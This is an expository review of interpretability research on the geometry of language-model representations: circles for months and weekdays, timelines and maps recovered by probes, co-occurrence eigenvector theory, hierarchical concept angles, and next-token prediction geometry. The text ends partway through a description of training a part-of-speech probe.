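Language models arrange words for time and place in circles, curves and maps. The attribute model treats each property as yes-or-no, such as whether a word is royal, but time and place vary by degree. *March* is next to *April* and half a year from *September*, and no single yes-or-no attribute captures that.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched the hidden states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one direction. In both models, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century did too. Engels and colleagues count a circle as one two-dimensional feature because its two coordinates depend on each other, so a month's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical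 positions.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for maps and timelines in the Llama-2 models. They ran tens of thousands of names through each model, took the hidden state at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict a location or a date. The table gives the results for the largest model on names that were not used to train the probes. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so a perfect score is 1.

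| Names | Predicted quantity | Linear probe (R²) | Nonlinear probe (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| places in the world | latitude and longitude | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| places in the US | latitude and longitude | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| places in New York City | latitude and longitude | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| historical figures | year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| songs, films and books | release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
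| news headlines | publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, so location and date are linearly encoded. But a probe could produce a world map from a model that only represents which country each place is in, by giving every country its average latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld whole countries from the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 50%. The error was 7% when the probe was trained on other places in the same country and 16% when it was not. The probe tended to put a withheld country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own map, which the probe must learn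 to convert into latitude and longitude.

### How distance produces waves

Karkada and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, trace the circles, curves and maps to one property of text, which they call translation symmetry. Co-occurrence has this symmetry if it depends only on how far apart two words are in time or space:

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,\tilde C(\mathrm{dist}(i,j))$$

*January* and *February* should then co-occur more often than chance by the same factor as *November* and *December*. Each entry of *M\**, the table that word2vec-like models compress, depends only on this factor, so it also depends only on distance.

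In real text, the score for a pair of months depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, counted months in 17 million words of Wikipedia and replaced each pair's score with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. These averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the original scores.

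Four seasons are enough to show how a circle follows. Suppose that each season has a score of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season (the numbers are invented):

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right. The eigenvectors are:

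| Values for winter, spring, summer, autumn | Calculation | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 | 1.9 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 | 0.3 |

To get coordinates, we scale each list to length 1 and multiply by the square root of its eigenvalue, as with *king* and *queen*. The constant list gives every season the same coordinate, which disappears when we subtract the average vector. The two lists with eigenvalue 0.9 give:

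- *winter* = (0.67, 0)
- *spring* = (0, 0.67)
- *summer* = (−0.67, 0)
- *autumn* = (0, −0.67)

All four seasons are 0.67 from the centre and a quarter-turn apart, in calendar order. They lie on a circle because the two eigenvalues are equal. With unequal eigenvalues, the circle would stretch into an ellipse. Moving every season on by one leaves the table unchanged but turns the eigenvector (1, 0, −1, 0) into (0, 1, 0, −1), so by this translation symmetry the two must have the same eigenvalue.

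The last list adds a third coordinate, which is 0.27 for winter and summer and −0.27 for spring and autumn. This coordinate bends the circle into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp. Karkada and colleagues found this saddle in the vectors for the months.

The same reasoning works for any number of words spaced evenly around a cycle. Take *n* words and give the word at position *x* the value cos(*θx*), where *θ* is 2π*k*/*n* and *k* is the number of complete waves in the cycle. The words *d* steps before and *d* steps after *x* have the same association *C*(*d*) with it, and their values add up to 2 cos(*θd*) cos(*θx*). Every such pair contributes a multiple of cos(*θx*), so the whole row adds up to cos(*θx*) times a fixed number:

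$$\lambda_k=\sum_{d=0}^{n-1}C(d)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kd}{n}\right)$$

The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue λₖ. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and together they place the words on a circle.

Slow waves usually have the largest eigenvalues. If association fades gradually with distance, a slow wave gives close neighbours similar values, and their strong associations add up. A fast wave gives neighbours opposite signs, so the same associations cancel, as the two 0.4s did in the last line for the seasons. The main shape for the months is therefore the circle with one wave per year. Storan and colleagues measured the angles between months in word vectors. Neighbouring months should be 30° apart on this circle, and the median step was 31°. On the next circle, with two waves per year, the step should be 60° and was 66°.

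### Timelines and maps

Years lie on a line from 1700 to 2020 and do not wrap around. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for associations between years that fade exponentially with the time between them, which fits the counts for years well. The eigenvectors are again waves, but their wavelengths no longer divide the line evenly, and sines and cosines no longer come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. The leading wave has opposite signs in the early and late years. The next is high in the middle and low towards both ends. Plotted against each other, these two waves trace a horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples. This fits the ring of years in GPT-2, which on this account has a gap between its first and last years.

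Word vectors trained on Wikipedia follow the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that their years co-occur in unusual ways, which breaks the symmetry. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the way years are written also affects the curve. The model splits a year into separate digits, so its hidden states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are more alike than expected from the dates alone.

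Places are spread unevenly over two dimensions, so the equations have no neat solution. Karkada and colleagues built a table for the 48 contiguous US states in which association depends only on the distance between the states' centres, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary gradually across the map, for example from one side of the country to the other. The researchers found similar patterns in word vectors, in a model that produces sentence vectors and in Gemma 2 2B. But the agreement is qualitative. They set the table's two parameters by eye and left out Gemma's leading component because it mostly separated states with two-token names, such as *New York*, from the rest.

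Storan and colleagues extended the mathematics to other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere. If the co-occurrence of two stars' names depends only on the angle between the stars in the sky, their vectors should consist of spherical harmonics, which are like waves on a sphere. They found these patterns, in order from slow to fast, in the hidden states of five of the seven language models they examined. Word vectors from four astronomy books, totaling 131,000 tokens, also placed objects roughly where they belong in the sky. The average cosine between an object's true direction and its position in the vectors was 0.55.

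### Reading coordinates from waves

Waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a date or a latitude, even though none of the principal components need be a date or a latitude. The probe takes a weighted sum of components, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Slow waves supply its overall slope and faster ones correct the details. Karkada and colleagues proved a limit on the error that remains when the best probe uses only the first *r* components:

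$$\varepsilon^2(r)\sim r^{-1/D}$$

Here ε² is the squared error relative to the size of the coordinates, and *D* is the number of dimensions, which is 1 for time and 2 for a map. Halving this limit on the squared error takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

The proof covers only words spaced evenly on a continuum that wraps around, and it assumes that slower waves have larger eigenvalues. Years don't wrap around, so Karkada and colleagues tested them separately. They trained probes on the vectors for 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020, then tested the probes on 60 other years. As the number of components increased, the training error fell at about the predicted rate. The test error jumped when the number of components reached 60, because the probe could then fit its training years perfectly, including their irregularities. Penalising large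 weights in the probe removed the jump.

Gurnee and Tegmark's results from probing Llama-2 are compatible with this. Their probes put names in roughly the right order using only a few principal components, but needed many more components to predict dates and coordinates accurately.

### Removing the months

So far, the circle of months seems to depend on how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by deleting that information. They describe the test in their abstract as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they edited the table of counts. They set the count for every pair of months to its chance level, which makes the pair's entry in *M\** zero, and computed new vectors of 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

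The months still formed a circle in the right order, though Karkada and colleagues left *May* out of the analysis because of its other meaning. The dot products between the new month vectors also came close to the scores they had deleted. This result depends on compression. Vectors with enough dimensions to fit the table exactly would also reproduce the zeros, whereas vectors with fewer dimensions keep only patterns that many words share.

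Time of year is such a pattern. *Ski* occurs more with *December* than with *August*, and *beach* and *hurricane* do the reverse. Karkada and colleagues treat time of year as a latent variable, an unobserved factor that affects how often many words occur. Each word *i* has a peak time *tᵢ*, and its probability at time *t* is

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_i)\bigr)$$

where *g* is highest at 0 and averages to zero over the year. If two words are independent once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence rate that depends only on the time between their peaks. Translation symmetry is then a consequence of the model and no longer an assumption.

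For example, suppose every seasonal word is 80% more frequent than average at its peak and 80% less frequent half a year later, with a smooth cosine wave in between. Two words with the same peak will co-occur 1.32 times as often as chance predicts. This ratio falls to 1 for words that peak three months apart and to 0.68 for words that peak six months apart. The same ratios apply to words like *ski* and *beach* as to month names like *January* and *July*.

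The deletion changes 144 of the table's 625 million entries. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, like those of the binary attributes, so in a large enough vocabulary the deletion does not change the leading eigenvectors.

To check whether seasonal words were responsible, Karkada and colleagues built a tiny table from the 12 months and 10 highly seasonal words, again with no information about pairs of months. The months formed a circle. When they used the number words from *one* to *seventeen* instead of the seasonal words, the months had no clear order. Adding more words improved the reconstruction, and seasonal words improved it faster than random ones. They had picked the seasonal words by how closely their vectors aligned with those of the months, so the experiment shows that these words are enough to restore the circle, but not how much each kind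 of word contributes in ordinary training.

### Kinds and sub-kinds

Words for kinds of things are nested, with *owl* under *bird*, *bird* under *animal* and *animal* under *organism*. These relations form a tree rather than a line or a set of independent attributes. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) explain the tree's geometry with a similar assumption about distance. They use WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general and more specific ones, and measure distance as the number of links between two words. *Bird* and *animal* are one link apart, and *bird* and *fish* are two.

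They assume that words co-occur less, relative to chance, as this distance grows. This holds on average in Wikipedia, where the mean entry of *M\** at distance *d* is close to 1.967*e*^(−1.235*d*). That gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 at one link, 0.17 at two, 0.05 at three and 0.01 at four. Individual pairs vary around these averages, and the theory does not account for this variation.

Consider a tree of seven words. *Organism* branches into *plant* and *animal*, *plant* into *flower* and *tree*, and *animal* into *bird* and *fish*. Assign 1 to *flower*, −1 to *tree* and 0 to the rest. The row for *flower* gives 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80, and the row for *tree* gives −1.80. Every other word is equally far from both, so its row gives 0. The list is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. By symmetry, the contrast between *bird* and *fish* has the same eigenvalue. The other leading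 eigenvectors take more arithmetic:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| all seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| *plant*, *flower*, *tree* against *animal*, *bird*, *fish* | 2.71 |
| *flower* against *tree* | 1.80 |
| *bird* against *fish* | 1.80 |

Broad distinctions have larger eigenvalues than fine ones. Nava and Wyart proved this for any tree in which every word above the bottom level has the same number of branches, provided that association is positive and always falls with distance. A split near the top involves more words, and the associations among words on the same side add up. If training learns the components with the largest eigenvalues first, as it does in the simplified word2vec, a model will separate plants from animals before it separates birds from fish.

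Branches of WordNet are irregular, so Nava and Wyart sampled regular 15-word trees from them. They compared the leading eigenvectors that the theory predicts with those of actual word vectors, computed directly from *M\**. The two matched much better than they did after shuffling the words, even when they shuffled only the words within each tree. Only 21 starting words had enough descendants for a 15-word tree. For seven-word trees, 144 did, and most of these trees matched the theory better than their shuffled versions.

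They repeated the test on Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. The model has one of these vectors for each token, and it scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final hidden state. These vectors also matched the predicted patterns much better than shuffled words did. In hidden states from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama-3.2-1B, the match was much weaker, but still better than with shuffled words.

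### Two explanations of the right angles

Before Nava and Wyart, Kiho Park and colleagues explained the geometry of hierarchies by what it lets a model do. In this functional account, as Nava and Wyart describe it, a direction represents a concept if moving along it makes the model more likely to express that concept without affecting unrelated ones. Changing *bird* to *fish* should change the kind of animal, but not the probability that the word names an animal.

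This requirement leads to right angles. Suppose that the vector for the concept *animal* is (2, 0), for *bird* (2, 1) and for *fish* (2, −1). The steps from *animal* to *bird*, (0, 1), and from *bird* to *fish*, (0, −2), are both at right angles to *animal*, so neither changes the dot product with *animal*, which stays at 4. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for WordNet concepts from a language model's unembedding vectors and found that the step from a parent concept to its child was nearly at right angles to the parent.

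Nava and Wyart ran the same test on Gemma and on artificial vectors built only from their fitted curve of co-occurrence against distance. Both gave angles close to 90°, and both moved away from 90° when the researchers replaced each true parent with a random concept. The artificial vectors serve no function, so near-perpendicular steps are not evidence for the functional account. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation of word vectors may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". This is convincing for word2vec but goes further than the experiment for Gemma, because the experiment shows only that co-occurrence is enough to produce such angles, and other parts of Gemma's training may also have contributed to them.

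The two accounts make different predictions. Only the co-occurrence account explains why broad distinctions should have larger eigenvalues than fine ones, and the tests on both kinds of vector support this. On the functional account, small departures from 90° are noise around an exact right angle, whereas the co-occurrence model produces angles that are slightly off even without noise. Researchers could check whether the departures in a language model match those predicted from the co-occurrence counts.

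A more direct test would alter the training text so that close relatives in the tree, such as *bird* and *fish*, rarely occur near each other or near the same words, while predicting the text still requires treating both as animals. If a model trained on that text still had the right angles, pairwise counts could not fully explain them. Intervening on a direction so that the model outputs *fish* instead of *bird* would not answer this question, because it would show what the direction does but not why training produced it.

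### Where the explanations stop

No single theory yet covers attributes, continua and hierarchies together. Karkada and colleagues combined attributes and continua in a model where every word has a time of year and a set of yes-or-no attributes, each of which affects co-occurrence independently. PMI is then the sum of a seasonal part and an attribute part. Some eigenvectors are waves that vary only with the season, while others depend only on the attributes, so the same word vectors can contain both circles and parallelograms.

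Trees are harder to fit into this account. Nava and Wyart's proof also relies on a symmetry, in which swapping the two branches below a word leaves all distances unchanged. But the theorems of Storan and colleagues require a symmetry that can map any word in the set to any other, as shifting the calendar maps *March* to *August*. Swapping branches can map *bird* to *fish* but never to *animal*, so Storan and colleagues treat hierarchical geometry as a separate kind of structure.

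The theories also describe where words lie but not what the space between them represents. Engels and colleagues reported that mentioning an early hour shifts a weekday's hidden state towards the previous day and mentioning a late hour shifts it towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. The shifts were at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as *very rainy* caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation due to the hour lay outside the plane of the circle.

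They also collected nearly 50,000 passages of web text ending in a weekday. After they subtracted what each passage contributed regardless of the day, the hidden states fell into seven clusters with little between them, so the weekdays are better described as seven points in a circle than as a continuous ring. This may not hold for the year. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as *January 1*, as a single word, the 365 word vectors followed the curves that the theory predicts for a cycle.

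These theorems all concern static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, and both explanations of hierarchy also rest mainly on such vectors. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) point out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle names of several tokens, such as *Babe Ruth* (a *baseball player*). They study hierarchy across layers instead.

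The predicted shapes appear in hidden states, but there is no derivation of why they should. A derivation would have to account for context. Given only the word *May*, Gemma 2 2B places it off the circle of months at every layer. When *May* follows *The month of the year is*, the distortion fades from layer to layer. Pair counts alone can't produce this change, because they are the same whichever sentence the word is in.

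*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) studied how the average hidden state of each token changes from layer to layer, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. The average attention from each token to every other token predicted these changes better than co-occurrence did. But average attention correlates strongly with co-occurrence, which may be why shapes derived from word pairs appear in models that process whole sentences.

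## From word pairs to whole contexts

The theories of analogies, circles and trees all start from a table of word pairs. A model that predicts the next word learns instead from a context (all the text up to some point) and the word that came next. Its final hidden state has to represent the whole context. An explanation of hidden states therefore needs a table that pairs words with contexts.

### Contexts followed by the same words

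A next-word model such as Gemma scores each word by the dot product of that word's vector *w* and the final hidden state *h*, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{word }z\mid\text{context }j)=\frac{e^{\,w_z\cdot h_j}}{\sum_v e^{\,w_v\cdot h_j}}$$

A word's probability never reaches zero, however low its score is. Most words never follow a given context in the training text, so training can always improve the predictions a little by lowering those words' scores further. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) worked out that if training goes on long enough, the vectors keep growing but their directions settle. The final directions depend on which words follow each context, not on how often they do.

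The frequencies survive in a separate part of the scores, which stays finite. If two words *z* and *z′* both follow context *j*, their scores end up differing by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$(w_z-w_{z'})\cdot h_j=\log\frac{P(z\mid j)}{P(z'\mid j)}$$

Suppose *cat* follows a context twice as often as *dog*. During training, its score settles at 0.69 above that of *dog*. The gap between these two words and the words that never follow the context keeps widening. In word2vec, by contrast, the strength of an association determines the dot product.

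Two contexts with the same set of possible next words must separate the same words from the rest of the vocabulary, so their hidden states end up pointing the same way. To estimate the other angles, Zhao and colleagues use a simple table. It has a 1 where a word follows a context and a 0 where it does not, and they subtract each column's average:

$$\tilde S_{zj}=S_{zj}-\frac{n_j}{V}$$

Here *nⱼ* is the number of different words that follow context *j*, and *V* is the vocabulary size. The table gives the exact solution in symmetrical cases and a good approximation in their experiments.

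Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, studied this table with sentences of the form *The organism that … is …*. Here is a smaller, invented version with four possible next words:

| | moves about | makes food from sunlight | is warm-blooded | lives in water | grows from a bulb | bears acorns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
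| trout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tulip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| oak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the subtraction, the column for *moves about* is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and the column for *is warm-blooded* is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The cosine between them is 0.58. The cosine between *moves about* and *makes food from sunlight* is −1. Another context that *dog* and *trout* also follow, such as *has a brain*, would have the same column as *moves about*, so the cosine between the two would be 1.

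Like the PMI table, this table breaks down into components. Because its rows and columns stand for different things, each component consists of one list for the words and a matching list for the contexts, and has a singular value instead of an eigenvalue. The largest component, with a singular value of 1.73, gives the words the values (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants. The contrasts between *dog* and *trout* and between *tulip* and *oak* each have a singular value of 1. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's larger version, the first component also separated animals from plants, and the second separated mammals from other animals.

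They also proved that training learns the components with larger singular values first, and that the time to learn each component is inversely proportional to its singular value. The proof assumes a squared-error loss, which language models don't use, but a two-layer transformer (a network built from attention layers) trained with the usual loss learned in the same order. It separated animals from plants after 20 passes through the data, and learned finer groups such as *lives in water* between the 40th and 200th passes.

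Components from real text are harder to interpret. Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 10,000 frequent short contexts from a collection of children's stories and found that most single components had no clear meaning. But words with the same pattern of positive and negative values on the first five to seven components formed groups such as past-tense verbs and proper names. The method also found recognisable groups in GPT-2's word vectors, although the researchers judged this by inspecting word lists.

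The hidden states of small transformers fit the theory well. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues trained a four-layer model on about 400 distinct five-word contexts from the same kind of stories. The states for *boy named Timmy. Timmy* and *kid called Lilly. She* became closely aligned, since similar words follow both. But this model met two conditions that full-size models don't. Training continued until its predictions were almost as good as the data allowed, and its vectors had more entries than its vocabulary had words. Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, has 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary and only 2,304 numbers in each hidden state.

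The theory also allows each context to have any vector, whatever words it contains. It can therefore explain why two contexts end up with similar vectors, but not how the network computes those vectors from the words.

### Most contexts occur only once

Phrases like *boy named Timmy. Timmy* recur in children's stories. But a context of several hundred words almost never recurs, so only one word follows it in the training text, and its column in the table has a single 1.

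If we keep only the last four columns of the example, every pair of columns has a cosine of −0.33. The context *is warm-blooded* is then no closer to *lives in water* than to *bears acorns*. All three components have the same singular value, so the contrast between animals and plants is no longer stronger than the others. Vardan Papyan and colleagues observed this arrangement in image classifiers in 2020 and named it neural collapse. After long training, a classifier's vectors for pictures of cars are as far from its vectors for trucks as from its vectors for dogs.

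Language models nonetheless group long contexts by meaning. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, looked for the source of this grouping in artificial languages where they knew the right groups in advance. In the simplest language, each example consists of an identity number, a colour word and a shape word, and the model has to predict a label:

- There are two colours and four shapes, which make eight labels, such as *red circle*.
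- Each colour and shape comes in three variants. *Dark red* and *light red* both count as red, but the model never sees the plain word *red* in its input.
- There are 800 examples, each with its own number, so no context occurs twice.

Nothing in the training signal makes *red circle* more like *red square* than like *blue star*. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes on this language for 10,000 passes through the data. At intervals, they computed the dot products between the final hidden states of all 800 examples and compared them with two ideal tables. One table counts how many attributes two examples share (two, one or none). The other records only whether the examples have the same label.

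After 30 passes, the hidden states of the largest model resembled the first table, with red circles closer to red squares than to blue stars. In some models the correlation with this table came close to 1. By the end of training the grouping had weakened, and the hidden states had moved towards the second table. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so a shortage of dimensions did not cause the grouping. Two examples with the same label also share both attributes, which could have inflated the early correlation. The researchers repeated the comparison with only pairs that had different labels, and the correlation still rose and fell.

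No two whole contexts are the same, but pairs of one input word and one label recur, and their statistics help explain the grouping. For example, *dark red* and *light red* both occur with the four red labels. At the start of training, each input word's vector moves towards the vectors of the labels that occur with it, so the vectors for these two words move in similar directions. Zhao and colleagues found the same rise and fall of the grouping in a model that only adds up the input words' vectors and scales the sum to length 1. They proved that, under certain conditions, this model's first training step moves the hidden states towards the grouping by shared attributes. Without the scaling, the grouping became permanent, so whether it later disappears depends on how the network is built.

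Two further languages were closer to real ones. In one, the classes of a sentence's subject and verb together determined the class of its object. In the other, brackets marked a tree structure, and the class of the last word depended on one earlier word that the tree picked out. Adding up word vectors is not enough for this language, because the same words in a different tree can require a different answer. The hidden states still grouped by the relevant class early on and partly lost the grouping later, though narrow models kept more of it.

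These experiments show that grouping can arise without repeated contexts, but not that it arises this way in ordinary language models, which see most of their training text only once and may never reach the later stage. The toy models also made one prediction per example, whereas a language model predicts every word of a text, including the first few, whose short contexts do recur. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether these early predictions teach the model its groups or are too few to matter.

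### Facts and how often text states them

If pairs of words within a context matter, their counts should predict some of the structure in full-size models. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this for factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital or between a musician and an instrument. They looked for a linear relational embedding, a single linear formula that stands in for the model's own computation across a whole relation:

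$$o\approx Ws+b$$

In *Miles Davis plays the*, *s* is the hidden state of the subject, *Miles Davis*, at a middle layer. The vector *o* is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object, *trumpet*. The matrix *W* records how much each coordinate of *o* changes when each coordinate of *s* changes slightly, averaged over eight examples and multiplied by a scaling factor. If the formula works well, the same *W* and *b* also map *Cat Stevens* to *guitar*. The parallelograms of word analogies are the special case in which *W* leaves *s* unchanged and the formula only adds the same vector *b* to every subject.

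The researchers tested each formula by using it to edit a subject's hidden state to try to make the model give another subject's answer, such as *guitar* for Miles Davis. The relation's causality score is the share of edits that succeed. Because the test intervenes on the model, a high score is stronger evidence than a probe's ability to decode the answer.

Merullo and colleagues started with 25 relations and dropped one from the analysis because *Antarctica* was the answer to 74% of its questions. For two sizes of the language model OLMo, they searched about two trillion tokens of training text and counted how often each subject occurred in the same sequence as its object at eight stages of training. A relation's average co-occurrence count correlated with its causality score at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for counts of subjects alone and 0.59 for counts of objects alone.

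The average causality score exceeded 0.9 above a threshold of about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Relations that had passed the threshold by the first measurement, after 41 billion tokens, were already very likely to have good formulas. The number of exposures therefore seems to matter more than how far training has progressed. Larger models may need fewer exposures, but three models are too few to establish this, especially since GPT-J's co-occurrences were counted in whole documents rather than training sequences.

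The correlation does not show that co-occurrence causes the linear form, because Merullo and colleagues counted words in existing text without changing it. Countries and capitals often occur together, but they also occur in many other sentences from which a model could learn about them. Word2vec still completed many analogies, though fewer, after Chiang and colleagues removed the sentences that paired the words. The equivalent test would be to add or remove sentences that state particular facts, keep everything else as similar as possible, and retrain the language model.

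The counts also track the quality of the formulas more closely for whole relations than for single facts. Merullo and colleagues reversed the analysis by predicting counts from the quality of the formulas. For relations left out of the fitting, their predictions of how often an object occurred were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Their predictions of how often a particular subject and object occurred together were barely better than always guessing the average.

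Models can also recall facts without a good formula. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo's training text. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when its prompt included five examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Nobody has explained how the model retrieves the other answers.

### Word order

Counts of co-occurring words usually ignore order. *The dog bit the man* and *The man bit the dog* contribute the same pairs if the window covers the whole sentence. In 2021 Koustuv Sinha and colleagues tested how much a model loses if it never sees the right order by training versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on sentences with randomly shuffled words.

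After further training on particular tasks, the shuffled models still scored well on many tests of language understanding, and some probes could recover grammatical structure from them. Sinha and colleagues concluded that the success of such models comes almost entirely from statistics about which words occur together, including groups of more than two words. They also raised the possibility that the tests and probes require less knowledge of grammar than researchers had assumed.

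Mostafa Abdou and colleagues replied in 2022 that the models trained on shuffled text still had some information about word order. The earlier researchers had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in their original order. Shuffling the tokens themselves removed this clue but left a weaker one, because word frequencies vary with sentence length. Abdou and colleagues also found language-understanding tasks that need word order, often to a degree that later training could not make up for. Their results weaken the claim that co-occurrence is nearly enough, but don't explain why the models trained on shuffled text did so well on the other tasks.

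Both studies used models that fill in missing words. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2, which predicts the next word, on normal English and on altered versions of it. The models learned normal English more easily than the shuffled versions. This is unsurprising for random shuffling, which makes the next word harder to predict for any learner. But GPT-2 also learned less easily from versions that applied one fixed rearrangement to all sentences of the same length, which keeps the information about the original order. This suggests that natural word order helps such models learn, though it doesn't show how their hidden states represent that order.

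### What models learn first

A model could still learn the shapes derived from word pairs first, then build on them the computations that depend on order and context. Karkada and colleagues favour this view, and cite several studies in which networks learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex patterns.

In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) followed how the static vectors that a model looks up before its first layer change during training. They used 153 checkpoints from Pythia-12B and 186 from OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint, they measured the distances between pairs of word vectors and compared them with human similarity ratings, parts of speech and other grammatical classes.

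In Pythia, the match with one set of human ratings was close to its final level within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. The match with grammatical classes peaked at around 15% of training and then settled slightly lower. This decline is poor evidence of the process behind the loss of grouping in the toy languages, although the two look similar. It concerns static vectors rather than hidden states, and in OLMo the match with parts of speech kept rising.

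The final vectors also differ from ordinary co-occurrence vectors such as GloVe's. Pythia's final vectors correlated at 0.56 with human ratings of similarity, as between *car* and *truck*, but only at 0.21 with ratings of relatedness, as between *car* and *road*. GloVe's correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. Next-word prediction may explain the difference, since *car* and *truck* can follow many of the same contexts while *road* usually can't. But the two models also differ in training text and architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training task.

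The vectors of frequent words settled first, mostly because those words appeared more often in training. The 100 most common words lost all trace of their random starting vectors, while rarer words kept some trace to the end of training, even though each occurrence of a rare word changed its vector more than an occurrence of a common one. Function words such as *the* also settled before words such as *cat*, but Papadimitriou and Prince could not tell whether grammatical role or frequency was responsible.

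The vectors kept changing after the grammatical match peaked. The pairs that drew closest together late in training were rare technical nouns and their plurals. The early plateau therefore reflects the broad features the researchers measured, and doesn't mean the model had finished learning about words.

The dates also depend on which part of the model researchers study. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the output vectors, which turn the final hidden state into scores for words. In the Pythia models, broad categories such as nouns for animals became decodable from these vectors between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. That is much earlier than the 15% Papadimitriou and Prince report, but they measured when the match was best, not when it first appeared.

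He and colleagues also showed that a model's answers can lag behind its hidden states during training. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B ranked *is* above *are* as the continuation of *The keys to the cabinet*, but combining the same hidden state with the output vectors from the end of training reversed the ranking. In small models trained from scratch, raising the learning rate of the output vectors alone shortened this lag. When a model starts to get a construction right, it may therefore have represented the necessary information earlier and only then learned to use it in its output.

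None of this directly tests whether language models learn the components of the co-occurrence table in order of size. That would require computing the components from the training text and tracking each one across the saved stages. The existing measurements combine many components into one score. They show that much of the broad structure comes early, as the theory predicts, but many other theories would predict that too.

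### How context separates the two uses of *May*

Karkada and colleagues say that their theory does not explain how context moves *May* back towards the circle of months in Gemma 2 2B.

The theory of next-word prediction offers a partial explanation. *The month of the year is May* and *The month of the year is June* can continue in much the same ways, so their final hidden states should be similar. On its own, *May* can also be a verb followed by *I* or *we*, which seldom directly follow *June*. A context that rules out the verb removes these continuations, so the hidden state for *May* should then be similar to those for the other months.

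But this predicts only where the hidden state should end up after long training, not why it changes gradually from layer to layer or which earlier words cause the change. One clue that *May* names a month comes from word pairs, since *month* tends to occur near the names of months. We still lack a derivation of how training on such text produces attention that applies this clue to one occurrence of *May* and not to another.

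## What follows when information can be read out of a representation

Theories of co-occurrence and next-word prediction describe what vectors should contain, but to find out what a particular model's vectors contain, researchers usually train probes. This training changes the probe but not the language model.

### Training a probe

Part of speech is a common test case. The word *blind* is an adjective in *Love is blind* and a verb in *Greed can blind love*, so a probe needs some information about context to label both correctly. Training one takes four steps:

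1. Take sentences in which linguists have labelled every word. The Penn Treebank, a standard collection, has about 40,000 training sentences with 950,000 words and 45 labels, such as singular noun and plural noun.
2. Run each sentence through the language model and save every word's hidden state at one layer.
3. Train the probe to predict each word's label from its hidden state alone.
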